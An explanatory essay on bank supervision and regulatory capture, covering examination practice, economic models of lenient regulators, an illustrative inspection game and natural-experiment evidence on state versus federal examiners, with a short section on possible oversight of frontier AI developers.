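# Supervisory stance and regulatory capture in the oversight of AI developers

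## What supervision, supervisory stance and capture mean

Supervision is the continuing oversight of named firms by officials who can demand non-public information and use their judgement about when to act on it. The practice developed in banking. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed after 1863 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which still charters and examines national banks. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines also have supervisors, and some researchers now argue that the companies building the most capable AI systems should have them too.

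Supervisors who work under identical rules can behave very differently. Some send people to inspect firms, while others wait for firms to report and step in after a breach. Supervisors also differ in whether they let the cost to the firm influence their decisions. Economists, official inquiries and experimenters have studied whether waiting, or considering the firm's profits, leads supervisors to fail in predictable ways. Most of their evidence comes from industries other than AI.

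### Regulation, supervision, enforcement and audit

Regulation sets general rules, such as the minimum capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) that every bank of a given kind must hold. Enforcement imposes legal sanctions on a firm that has broken the law or behaved dangerously. An audit independently checks a firm's claims or practices against a stated standard. The auditor gives an opinion but normally cannot order changes. Supervision overlaps with all of these. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Such a supervisor can read internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. It can respond with informal advice, a demand for changes or something harsher.

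Supervisors' discretion matters most where no rule applies. Tarullo's law article *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, prompted by the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and two others, describes supervisors who routinely look for unsafe practices that no statute or regulation mentions. Most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding, but banks usually comply.

Tarullo begins his explanation of why banking needs such people by pointing out that nobody can measure a bank's probability of failure the way a pollution inspector can measure what leaves a chimney. The rules therefore set limits on proxies for it, chiefly capital and liquid assets, and a bank can respect those limits while its risk grows. For example, the first international capital rules required no capital against a credit line of up to one year and some capital against a longer one. Banks then wrote a large share of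 their lines for just under a year, which broke no rule but left them with more risk than the rule-makers had assumed. Two supervisors from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw and reported this change, which was not visible to the public.

Tarullo uses examples like this to propose both a purpose for supervision and a limit on it. In his view, supervisors should protect the balance between lending and safety that the rules strike, but should not use private pressure to raise the requirements. Congress has never said how safe it wants supervisors to make banks, and the agencies have not adopted a principle of their own.

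### A year of bank examination

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Their routines differ in detail but follow a similar course each year.

Each bank files a standard quarterly report of its balance sheet, income and bad loans. Examiners compare the figures with earlier quarters and with similar banks, decide where trouble is most likely, and ask the bank for documents. They can use more than the accounts to choose what to test. In consumer compliance, FDIC examiners will also consider complaints, growth in a product and the results of earlier examinations, according to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026).

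Supervisors then conduct examinations, in which they inspect a firm's records, practices and staff themselves rather than reading what the firm submits. The difference is large for banks. A balance sheet shows the value of a bank's commercial property loans, but only the loan files show how carefully it lent the money, and poorly made loans can look healthy for years until a downturn. Examiners read the files, test the bank's risk models and question its managers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* notes that they may also carry out targeted examinations of known or potential risks.

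Examiners use their findings to score the bank on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the six components whose initials give the CAMELS rating system its name. They also give the bank an overall score. The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners use judgement to set the overall score rather than simply averaging the components. The FFIEC (2026), the council that coordinates examination standards, reported that the agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested the management score has tended to dominate the overall score. A bank with a poor score pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. A commercial bank must have an overall score of 1 or 2 before it may join a group with an investment bank.

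When examiners find a deficiency at a bank, they can bring it to the board's attention in a private notice called a matter requiring attention, or MRA. Since 2 November 2026 the OCC and the FDIC have had a binding standard for these notices, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises. An examiner may issue one for an actual violation of banking law. Otherwise the bank must have departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or cost the insurance fund money. For lesser weaknesses the examiner may offer a "supervisory observation", which managers need not act on or show to the board.

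Formal sanctions are more severe than notices. An agency can order a bank to cease and desist from a practice, remove its officers or impose fines, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance, which usually amounts to closing it. For sanctions based on an "unsafe or unsound practice", the new rule requires material harm to be likely, a higher bar than the reasonable expectation that suffices for an MRA. There is often a milder step between notices and formal sanctions. In consumer compliance, for example, National Law Review reports that the FDIC will generally offer an informal action before it pursues a formal one. The Federal Reserve did not join the August 2026 rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

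In its early decades the OCC had none of these intermediate sanctions and could punish a national bank for breaking the statute only by closing it. Closing a bank would often have deprived the local economy of credit, so the OCC sometimes let violations pass. This was a form of forbearance, which means delaying action against a firm that the supervisor knows, or should know, is in trouble. Congress added cease-and-desist orders and removals in 1966 and fines in 1978. After the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, it also required the agencies to take certain measures as a bank's capital falls. Apart from such mandates, supervisors still largely decide when to act.

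### Dedicated teams and secret findings

Each agency assigns dedicated teams to the largest banks. Each team monitors a single bank continuously and talks often with its officials, including about matters that no rule covers. Examiners learn things this way that they would not learn from a visit, and they also spend much of their working life with the people they oversee.

Almost everything bank examiners find stays secret. Their ratings, examination reports and letters are all confidential. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the bank examination privilege protects this "confidential supervisory information". Under the OCC's long-standing rules, even the bank itself needs permission to share it, with some exceptions. The OCC (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy: published criticism could frighten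 customers and start a run, and banks that feared exposure would tell examiners less. It nevertheless proposed in August 2026 to let banks share the material without permission in six situations, including merger negotiations and the hiring of a senior executive. It also acknowledged that the present rules make it harder for the public to hold the agency to account. Final enforcement orders are the main exception to this secrecy because the law requires their publication.

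Outsiders therefore tend to learn how a bank's examiners behaved only after the bank fails, when an inspector general must investigate if the failure caused a material loss to the insurance fund. This skews the public evidence about supervision towards mistakes, because a supervisor who quietly prevents a failure leaves no record comparable to the long public report that may follow a missed problem.

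### Supervisory stance

Supervisory stance is how readily a supervisor looks for problems and acts on them under a given set of rules. It can change even when the rules do not. In April 2026 senior officials sent Federal Reserve staff a memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), telling them not to assume that current practices should continue and to align their work with a new "direction and posture". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concluded that the updated principles favoured the banks on balance. By default, examiners now issue only an observation for a deficiency that a bank finds itself, and they should ordinarily rely on the bank's internal auditors when checking whether it has fixed a problem.

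One dimension of stance runs from passive to active. A passive supervisor relies on what the firm reports and acts mainly after a breach or a harm, while an active supervisor does its own inspections and acts on warning signs. Opponents of the August 2026 rule on MRAs said that it would discourage examiners from identifying risks early, and some held that weak policies and procedures can foreshadow financial trouble. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC replied that these critics had not demonstrated the link and that supervisory experience contradicted it. They also pointed out that an MRA can still be based on harm that has not yet happened, so the new standard narrows active supervision but does not end it.

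The other dimension is how much, if at all, the supervisor cares about the firm's profits. Any position on this dimension can combine with any position on the first. An examiner might examine a bank's loan files closely and then withhold an order because of what it would cost the shareholders. A supervisor who never visits a bank might still close it the day its reported capital falls below the minimum.

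"Passive" and "profit-sensitive" are used here as descriptions, not judgments. Profit-sensitive supervision covers two arrangements. A supervisor may weigh the firm's profits in its decisions even though its own budget does not depend on them. Or its income may come from the firm, as an auditor's does when the client pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Dependence on the firm's money creates an incentive even for someone who never consciously thinks about the firm's profits. A remedy for one arrangement may do nothing for the other. For example, paying the auditor from a public fund would not stop an official from worrying about a bank's earnings.

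### Capture and the other causes of leniency

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads regulation to serve the industry's interest instead of the public's. The influence can be material, such as the prospect of a well-paid job at the firm or a threat to the agency's budget. Cultural capture instead works through shared outlook, social contact and deference. Wills treats excessive deference as a weak form of capture and thinks the danger is greatest where firms can pay far more than the state.

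A supervisor can be lenient without being captured, because it may lack skill or staff. Tarullo cites a press report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervisory staff by 30 per cent. An agency with enough people can still be too badly organised to use them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has complained that committees proliferated, delaying action and obscuring accountability, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

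Political instruction is another cause. Elected governments choose the heads of agencies, who may order lighter supervision, and Tarullo interprets the policy of President Trump's appointees as an example. He also observes that the supervisory weaknesses at the three banks that failed in 2023 had lasted for years, under appointees of both parties, so political instruction is unlikely to be the only cause in those cases.

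Supervisors also make honest mistakes. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators let banks hold very little capital against top-rated mortgage securities that specialist insurers had guaranteed. When the housing market fell, some of the insurers could not pay. An examiner who had accepted those securities as safe could have sincerely believed they were.

Finally, a supervisor may be lenient because it has judged that growth justifies some risk. A bank that took no risk could hold only government bonds and would lend nothing to households or businesses. In the 1960s, when few detailed rules existed, supervisors in effect decided how many bank failures to accept for the sake of more credit, and accepting some may well have been sensible. This motive is easy to mistake for concern about profits, because leniency that keeps credit flowing also benefits the bank's shareholders.

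Different causes of leniency should produce different evidence. A shortage of examiners should reduce inspections of friendly and unfriendly firms alike, and inspections should recover when the agency hires. Political instruction should change the treatment of many firms at once, around a change of leadership. Honest mistakes should include some decisions that are too harsh. A deliberate choice to favor growth should come with reasons that officials will state in public. Capture should produce more leniency for firms that gain influence by hiring, lobbying or paying supervisors.

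Real cases are harder to classify, partly because an industry can lobby the politicians who then give the instruction. The revision of CAMELS is an example. In its May 2026 draft, the FFIEC cited an industry observation that management counted for too much in the overall score, and proposed to drop the instruction to give it special consideration. It also proposed to stop listing a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors among the factors in the management score. The FFIEC (2026) finalized the revised system in December and recommended that the agencies adopt it. *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that OCC examiners will use the old system until their agency adopts the new one. The industry got much of what it had asked for, as we would expect if the regulators were captured. But an industry complaint can be correct,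 and Tarullo, a critic of light-touch supervision, also wants supervisors to leave alone matters remote from a bank's safety.

### AI developers and the bodies that oversee them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test developers' models, often by agreement. Public regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, have legal powers over developers. Outside evaluators are private organisations, such as METR, that test models or review safety practices. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with a standing place inside the developer, including offices, accounts and internal documents. Audit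 firms can check a developer's claims against a stated standard. An independent verification organization is a private body that a government recognises or licenses to assess developers. Few of these bodies have both the access and the authority of a bank supervisor. For example, an institute that tests a model by agreement may learn a great deal about it but have no power to delay its release.

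## Economic models of lenient regulators

Economists have tried to explain lenient regulation by asking who gains from it. In their models, a regulator may want votes, a favour from the firm or a reputation for competence, and each motive produces leniency under different conditions. Later work adds a regulator who wants nothing from the firm but has come to share its managers' outlook.

### Concentrated gains and dispersed losses

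In 1971 most economists and policymakers assumed that governments regulate for the common good, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts. That year Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Unlike a firm, the state can compel people to do things. An industry gains more by using that power to keep rivals out than to obtain a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would soon attract new firms to share the money. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

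Stigler then explained why voters tolerate this. One of his examples is the quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Spread over some 200 million people, that is about $25 each, hardly enough to justify learning about the quota and organising against it. An oil refiner had far more at stake. Voters also cannot vote on oil quotas alone, because they choose a representative who will decide hundreds of matters. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten determined opponents at the next election, while few voters would notice the benefit to them. In return for favours, an industry gives the political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and help with fund-raising.

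Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He expected tighter limits where railway hauls were short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. All three expectations held for four-wheel trucks, and together the factors accounted for half the variation among the 48 states. For occupational licensing, he expected an occupation to be licensed earlier in states where it was larger and more urban, but over half of his estimates for eleven occupations were statistically insignificant. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising explanation available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research offered to support it.

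Stigler was explaining who obtains favourable rules, and his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. His reasoning extends to supervision if firms feel strictness more keenly than the public notices laxity. Tarullo describes this imbalance in banking. A bank knows at once when an examiner demands too much and can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress, but outsiders cannot tell whether the examiner has missed a flaw in the bank's risk model.

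Banking also fits Stigler's account less well because leniency can be popular outside the industry. In normal times households and businesses want credit, and few people lobby for less of it. Tarullo gives the example of guidance on commercial property lending that the banking agencies proposed in January 2006. The banks objected, and at a hearing that September a broad group of legislators from both parties complained that the agencies would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property.

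Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into mathematics and changed one of its conclusions. Stigler had described something like an auction, in which one group wins the right to tax everybody else. Peltzman asked how much a regulator who wants political support would actually give the winner. In his model the regulator maximises a majority, M:

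M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who gain from the policy, f is the net probability that a gainer will support the regulator, and h is the net probability that a loser will oppose it. Each extra dollar given to the gainers wins less support than the one before, and each extra dollar taken from the losers provokes more opposition. The regulator therefore stops before the industry has everything it could take. When the model is applied to prices, the regulator chooses a price between the competitive level and the monopoly price. It would serve producers alone only if raising the price further lost it no support among consumers.

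Peltzman predicted from this that regulation would favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions. When costs rise, the regulator makes consumers absorb part of the producers' loss, and when demand grows, it gives consumers part of the gain.

The same calculation applies to safety if strictness replaces price. A supervisor that depends on political support would enforce some standards, because people object to harm they can see. It would be most lenient about dangers they cannot see, for which h is close to zero. A visible disaster would raise h, so the supervisor should become stricter even if the law stayed the same. Bank examiners seem to follow this pattern. Tarullo cites research by Beyhaghi and colleagues in which examiners became more conservative after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions. This need not contradict Peltzman's prediction that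 expansions favour consumers. His consumers want low prices, whereas a bank's customers in a boom want loans, so leniency pleases them as well as the bank.

### A supervisor who can hide what it learns

Stigler and Peltzman say little about what a regulator knows that its superiors do not. This difference in knowledge is central to the model in Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, journal article 1991). In the model, a Congress pays a monopoly firm's costs and sets the terms for both the firm and the agency that supervises it.

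The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm is sure which. The firm can also lower its costs through effort that nobody else observes. Congress wants to pay no more than necessary, but an efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient. It then collects the payment meant for an inefficient firm and reaches the expected cost with less effort. The firm's gain from pretending is called its "rent".

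The agency's job is to detect when an efficient firm is pretending to be inefficient. With some probability it discovers the firm's true technology, and otherwise it finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency cannot forge evidence but can hide it by telling Congress that it found nothing. If the agency has discovered that the firm is efficient, hiding this lets the firm keep its rent, so the firm will pay the agency up to the value of that rent to stay silent.

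The payment need not be cash. Laffont and Tirole mention the hope of a later job with the firm, friendships with its staff, and the firm's restraint in not criticising the agency in public. They also mention help through politicians who have influence over the agency. A favour of this kind usually costs the firm more than it is worth to the official. If a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency a reward for damaging evidence of at least

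reward = rent ÷ (1 + λ)

In a hypothetical example where the hidden fact is worth 10 to the firm and λ is 1, the firm can offer the agency at most 5 in benefits, so a reward of 5 is enough to make the agency report honestly.

Rewarding the agency costs public money, so Congress also reduces what an efficient firm can gain by pretending to be inefficient. When the agency reports that it has found nothing, Congress pays a seemingly inefficient firm on terms closer to simple reimbursement of its costs. This gives a firm that really is inefficient less reason to economise. The threat of collusion therefore harms society through weaker incentives as well as through the expense of the agency's reward.

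In the model's equilibrium, nobody takes a bribe, because Congress has designed the rewards to prevent it. The threat of collusion still shapes the rules, so an absence of bribes does not show that the threat is harmless. Laffont and Tirole therefore regard observable collusion as only a small part of the problem.

They also disagree with Stigler about who has influence. In their model, the only favour the agency can do for a group is to withhold information from Congress, so a group has power only if it benefits from Congress's ignorance. Consumers who want a large output at a low price benefit when Congress is informed, so they have no reason to pay the agency, however much they have at stake. Environmentalists who want a smaller output because production pollutes benefit from Congress's ignorance, as does the firm. When Congress cannot shut the firm down, better-organised environmentalists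 can even increase the firm's rent, so opposing lobbies do not necessarily cancel each other out.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies. Laffont and Tirole treat Congress as benevolent, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. Legislators who gain from leniency would not want to reward damaging evidence. The model also fixes the chance that the agency discovers the truth, as if this depended only on its budget. It therefore describes an agency that looks for evidence and conceals what it finds, and leaves out the passive supervisor, who can avoid finding damaging evidence by not looking.

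Economists have since modeled how these relationships work over time. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) model a firm and a policymaker who deal with each other indefinitely, while the agency's experts come and go. The experts can sometimes hide evidence, as in the earlier model, but the firm now has a lasting relationship to protect and each expert has a career to consider. Studies of bank examiners' careers provide evidence on whether examiners trade leniency for jobs.

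### Forbearance to protect a reputation

A supervisor may delay action even if the firm offers nothing. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of American mortgage lenders failed at great cost to taxpayers, the economist Edward Kane tried to explain why supervisors had let insolvent lenders stay open while their losses grew. In Tarullo's summary, Kane argued that closing a lender would have looked like an admission that its supervisor had failed. Kane thought that supervisors also hoped for better-paid jobs after government, and so tried to delay closures until they had left with their reputations intact. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) gives a similar explanation but, in Tarullo's account, bases it on the damage to reputation alone.

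Suppose that a bank's debts exceed its assets by 100. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurance fund loses 100. If the supervisor waits a year, the bank has a 20 per cent chance of recovering completely and an 80 per cent chance of losing another 100. Waiting costs the fund 160 on average, so an official who cared only about the fund would close the bank now. But an official who will leave within the year has a reason to wait, because closure today would certainly damage the official's reputation, while waiting leads either to a recovery or to a failure under a successor. The bank's owners also prefer to wait, because their shares are already worthless and they gain from any recovery. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection".

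The bank's owners benefit in this example even though the supervisor never thinks about the bank's profits. The model predicts late closures, larger eventual losses, and longer delays as an official's departure approaches.

Tarullo considers the model an important starting point but doubts that it explains much of supervision today. Kane himself gave some other explanations for leniency. He noted that Congress had resisted charging riskier lenders more for deposit insurance and had pressed supervisors not to close institutions. He also accepted that supervisors may not have recognised the danger until many lenders were already badly damaged. To an outside observer, leniency from those causes would have looked much like the leniency the model describes.

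Tarullo adds that the model treats agency leaders and examiners as one group. The leaders serve limited terms and may well be thinking about their next job. Many examiners expect to stay in government, and they cannot overrule their leaders' decision to keep a bank open. The model's account of officials waiting to leave therefore fits the leaders better than the examiners.

Tarullo's most important objection is that gambling for resurrection makes sense only when a bank is close to failure, but supervisors have also been lax with banks in no immediate danger. The inspector general's review after a costly failure usually assigns some blame to the examiners, so an examiner worried about their reputation should act early and firmly, while the bank is still sound. Tarullo also observes that supervisors do not seem to have delayed closing banks during the 2007–2009 crisis. Some economists have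 argued that forbearance can serve the public during a spreading crisis.

He is also sceptical of the simple claim that examiners go easy on a bank in the hope that it will hire them. A bank has good reason to prefer a rigorous analyst to a compliant one.

Tarullo's own explanation is about careers inside the agency. Leaders cannot watch everything examiners do, so they issue priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who neglects an item on the list may be in trouble this year, whereas the failure of any particular bank is unlikely and probably years away. Examiners therefore work carefully on listed risks and have little time for unlisted ones. Even leaders who want strict supervision can produce this outcome by adding items to the list. Tarullo has no formal model. He relies on conversations over the years in which supervisors gave him versions of this explanation, and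 he describes those conversations as unscientific. But his account explains how supervisors can irritate a bank with minor demands and still miss the weakness that makes it fail.

### Leniency without a reward

James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), a chapter about American financial regulators. He wanted to explain how officials could adopt the industry's positions while sincerely believing that they were serving the public. He proposed that regulators are more likely to accept an argument from people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, or people in their social networks. These influences matter most when the question is complex and the evidence allows more than one answer, because officials then have to decide partly by whom they trust.

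Kwak's mechanism calls for different remedies from Laffont and Tirole's. A bonus for reporting damaging evidence does little if the examiner has seen the evidence and does not think it damaging. A ban on later employment in the industry would also not change the views of an examiner who does not want to leave. If Kwak is right, leniency should grow with contact and admiration, even among officials who have nothing to gain, and should be greater on difficult technical questions than on simple ones.

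It is hard to test whether prestige and personal ties sway officials, because experts often agree for good reasons. An official may accept a bank's argument because a prestigious acquaintance made it or because it is sound. To separate the two, a researcher would need cases in which officials heard the same argument from people of different standing, or in which chance determined who spent time with whom.

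### An inspection game

The models so far explain why a regulator might care about a firm's profits or share its view of the risks. A simple inspection game, using invented numbers, shows how such a regulator would affect firms' behaviour.

A firm can save 10 by skimping on a safety standard. If the regulator inspects a firm that has skimped, the firm loses 60 in profit by correcting the fault and pays a fine of 40. When the chance of inspection is p, the firm expects to lose 100p by skimping, so it skimps if p is below 10 per cent.

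The regulator decides whether to inspect without knowing what the firm has done. An inspection costs the regulator 2. If the firm has skimped, an inspection gets the problem corrected and averts harm worth 40 to the public. The regulator may also subtract the firm's lost profit of 60, weighted by w, from this benefit. At w = 0 it ignores the lost profit, and at w = 1 it treats a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar of harm. It ignores the fine because the fine only moves money from the firm to the state.

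Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If every firm complied, inspections would be a waste and the regulator would stop making them. Firms would then skimp, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The equilibrium is a mixture in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. For firms, that requires an inspection rate of exactly 10 per cent. For the regulator, the expected benefit of an inspection must equal its cost. If q is the share of firms that skimp,

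q × (40 − 60w) = 2, so q = 2 ÷ (40 − 60w)

The table gives the results for several weights. The last column is the average harm per firm that inspection fails to prevent.

| Weight on the firm's profit (w) | Firms that skimp | Firms inspected | Harm per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 7.2 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 10% | 18 |
| 0.64 or more | 100% | 0% | 40 |

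A regulator that gives profit half the weight of harm has four times as many violations as one that ignores profit, but it carries out just as many inspections. The inspection rate is the same because it depends on the firm's gains and losses, which have not changed. If a regulator begins to care more about profit and cuts its inspection rate below 10 per cent, more firms skimp. Violations eventually become so common that the regulator finds inspection worthwhile again, and the rate returns to 10 per cent with more firms skimping than before.

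As the regulator becomes more sensitive to profits, violations therefore rise first, while the number of inspections stays the same until w exceeds about 0.63. Above that threshold, even an inspection certain to find a violation is worth less to the regulator than the 2 it costs, so the regulator never inspects and every firm skimps. Below it, anyone who judged the regulator by its number of inspections would notice no change. Its inspectors would even look more effective as w rose from 0 to 0.5, because they would find a violation in 20 per cent of their visits instead of 5 per cent.

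The weight w at which the regulator stops inspecting falls as correction becomes more expensive for the firm. If correction costs the firm 300 instead of 60, and the harm to the public remains 40, the regulator stops inspecting once w exceeds about 0.13. The firm would lose more from an inspection, but that cannot deter it once inspections have stopped. Slight sympathy for a firm can therefore have the same effect as strong sympathy if correction is expensive enough.

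Higher fines do not change the share of firms that skimp in this game, because the regulator responds by inspecting less. If a larger fine raises the cost of being caught from 100 to 200, the regulator can halve its inspection rate to 5 per cent and still keep firms indifferent between skimping and complying. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1, however, halves the share of firms that skimp at any weight below the point of collapse.

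A binding commitment to inspect would help more. If the regulator had to inspect slightly more than 10 per cent of firms whatever it expected to find, every firm would comply, at a cost of about 0.2 per firm. But the regulator must also be committed to ordering the correction of any faults it finds. Ordering a correction brings a benefit of 40 and a cost of 60, which the regulator multiplies by its weight w. A regulator with a weight above two-thirds would rather leave the fault alone, and firms that expected this would skimp despite the inspections. The measures that Congress requires as a bank's capital falls are a commitment to act once a problem has been found.

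The game also shows why motives are hard to infer from results. Suppose a regulator gives no weight to profit but has come to believe, through the influences that Kwak describes, that skimping causes harm of only 10. It tolerates skimping by 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, of firms. A regulator that estimates the harm correctly and gives profit a weight of 0.5 tolerates the same share. An observer could not use data on inspections and violations to distinguish the two, although the first needs better information and the second needs different incentives.

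### From a model to an accusation of capture

A model can show that an incentive is enough to produce leniency under stated assumptions, and it can identify what to look for, such as closures that cluster after officials depart or violations that rise while inspections stay level. It cannot show how often real supervisors respond to the incentive, because the modeller chooses the weights and payoffs. The inspection game would work just as well for an industry whose regulators give the incentive no weight. The models also omit much that could matter, including professional pride, courts, journalists and the firm's fear of an accident.

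Daniel Carpenter and David Moss worried that people allege capture too easily, often by pointing out that an industry liked a decision. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set a stricter test. The accuser should first give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, then show that policy shifted from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about.

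Several of the mechanisms above harm the public but would not count as capture under this test. An official who keeps an insolvent bank open to protect a reputation helps the bank's owners, but this is not capture unless the bank sought the delay. Tarullo's checklist leads supervisors to miss risks without any action by industry. Cultural capture is harder to classify, because an outlook can spread through ordinary contact without anyone at the firm intending it. The test probably misses some real influence, since firms rarely record such intentions, but it prevents accusers from treating every lenient decision as proof of capture.

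Carpenter and Moss also call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Capture is strong when the public would do better if the government abolished or replaced both the regulation and the agency. If an industry had deliberately brought about the regulator's concern for profit in the inspection game, a weight of 0.5 on profit would be weak capture, because harm per firm would be 7.2, compared with 40 without a regulator. At weights above 0.63, the public would pay for an agency that prevented no harm. Stigler's airline board could be even worse, because a regulator that keeps out competitors causes harm that would not occur without it.

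## Natural experiments in bank examination

Comparing strictly supervised banks with leniently supervised ones reveals little about the effects of strictness. Agencies send more examiners to weak banks, so strict supervision and failure tend to occur together even if the supervision helps. Banks also choose their regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for savings institutions, after the OCC began to look harder at its property appraisals. Economists have therefore searched for cases in which a law or an accident determined how strictly examiners treated a bank.

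### One bank, two examiners

Between 1996 and 2010, about four in five American commercial banks held a state charter. Each of these banks has two supervisors, a state agency and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. In 1994 Congress allowed the agencies to take turns, so that banks would not face two examinations in the same year. State examiners lead one examination, and federal examiners lead the next 12 or 18 months later.

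In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) used the rotation between state and federal examiners to study 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and the same CAMELS rating scale. The calendar determines which of them comes next, so if a bank's loans start to go bad, a state examiner is as likely as a federal one to arrive first. A systematic difference between their ratings must therefore come from the examiners or from the way banks prepare for them.

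In slightly simplified form, the comparison is an equation:

rating = bank average + quarter average + β × F

F is 1 when a federal agency leads the examination and 0 when the state does. The bank average removes permanent differences between banks, and the quarter average removes changes that affect all banks at once. β is the number of points that federal leadership adds to the same bank's rating. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it at 0.095 on the five-point scale, where a higher score is worse. Because ratings seldom change, this equals about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for management (0.119), the component that depends most on the examiner's judgement, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

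The difference is easier to see in the examinations that changed a rating.

| Federal agency in the rotation | Downgrades: federal / state | Upgrades: federal / state |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% / 27% | 35% / 65% |
| FDIC | 60% / 40% | 46% / 54% |
| Both together | 62% / 38% | 45% / 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as downgrading banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The ratio is 1.6 overall, 2.7 where the Federal Reserve takes part and 1.5 where the FDIC does. State examiners also gave more upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one.

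### What the banks reported

Banks' accounts also changed with the examiner. During federal turns, the share of loans that banks reported as nonperforming rose by 0.038 percentage points, from an average of about 1.2 per cent. Capital ratios rose slightly and profits fell slightly. These effects are small, at 3 to 5 per cent of a bank's usual variation, but a turn lasts only four to six quarters. The change of examiner gave borrowers no reason to stop paying, and Agarwal and colleagues infer that federal examiners made banks admit to problems and correct them.

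Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination. This preparation would make the two kinds of examiner look more alike, so the true difference in strictness is probably larger than the measured one.

The start of the rotation provides a second test. Federal examiners had visited these banks in every cycle before it began, and visited in every other cycle afterwards. Compared with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed, the rotating banks then received ratings 0.08 points better and reported fewer bad loans. Alternating the two agencies therefore made supervision more lenient than it had been when the stricter federal examiners came every cycle.

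### Did the leniency do harm?

A tough rating can be wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to become "problem banks", with an overall rating of 4 or 5. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 per cent more likely to become one. The estimate controls for the bank's average past rating and for the possibility that examiners disagree more about complicated banks.

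However, the outcome is a supervisory rating that strict federal examiners help assign. Actual failures are better evidence, but they are too rare for the same test. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared states, and found wider gaps in states where more banks failed and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. A weak local economy could produce both the failures and the gaps. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not establish causation, and that the ideal number of problem banks may be above zero.

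They also considered whether the arrangement might be efficient, with quick state examinations alternating with thorough federal ones. But state examiners often upgraded banks after federal examiners had downgraded them, and a quick examination would not normally overturn the findings of a thorough one.

### Capture, local jobs or lack of skill

Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation for the leniency between versions of the paper. In the 2012 abstract, they wrote that capture by industry constituents and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. In 2013 they attributed the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and a lack of resources, and reported no support for corruption, a category that included capture by banks.

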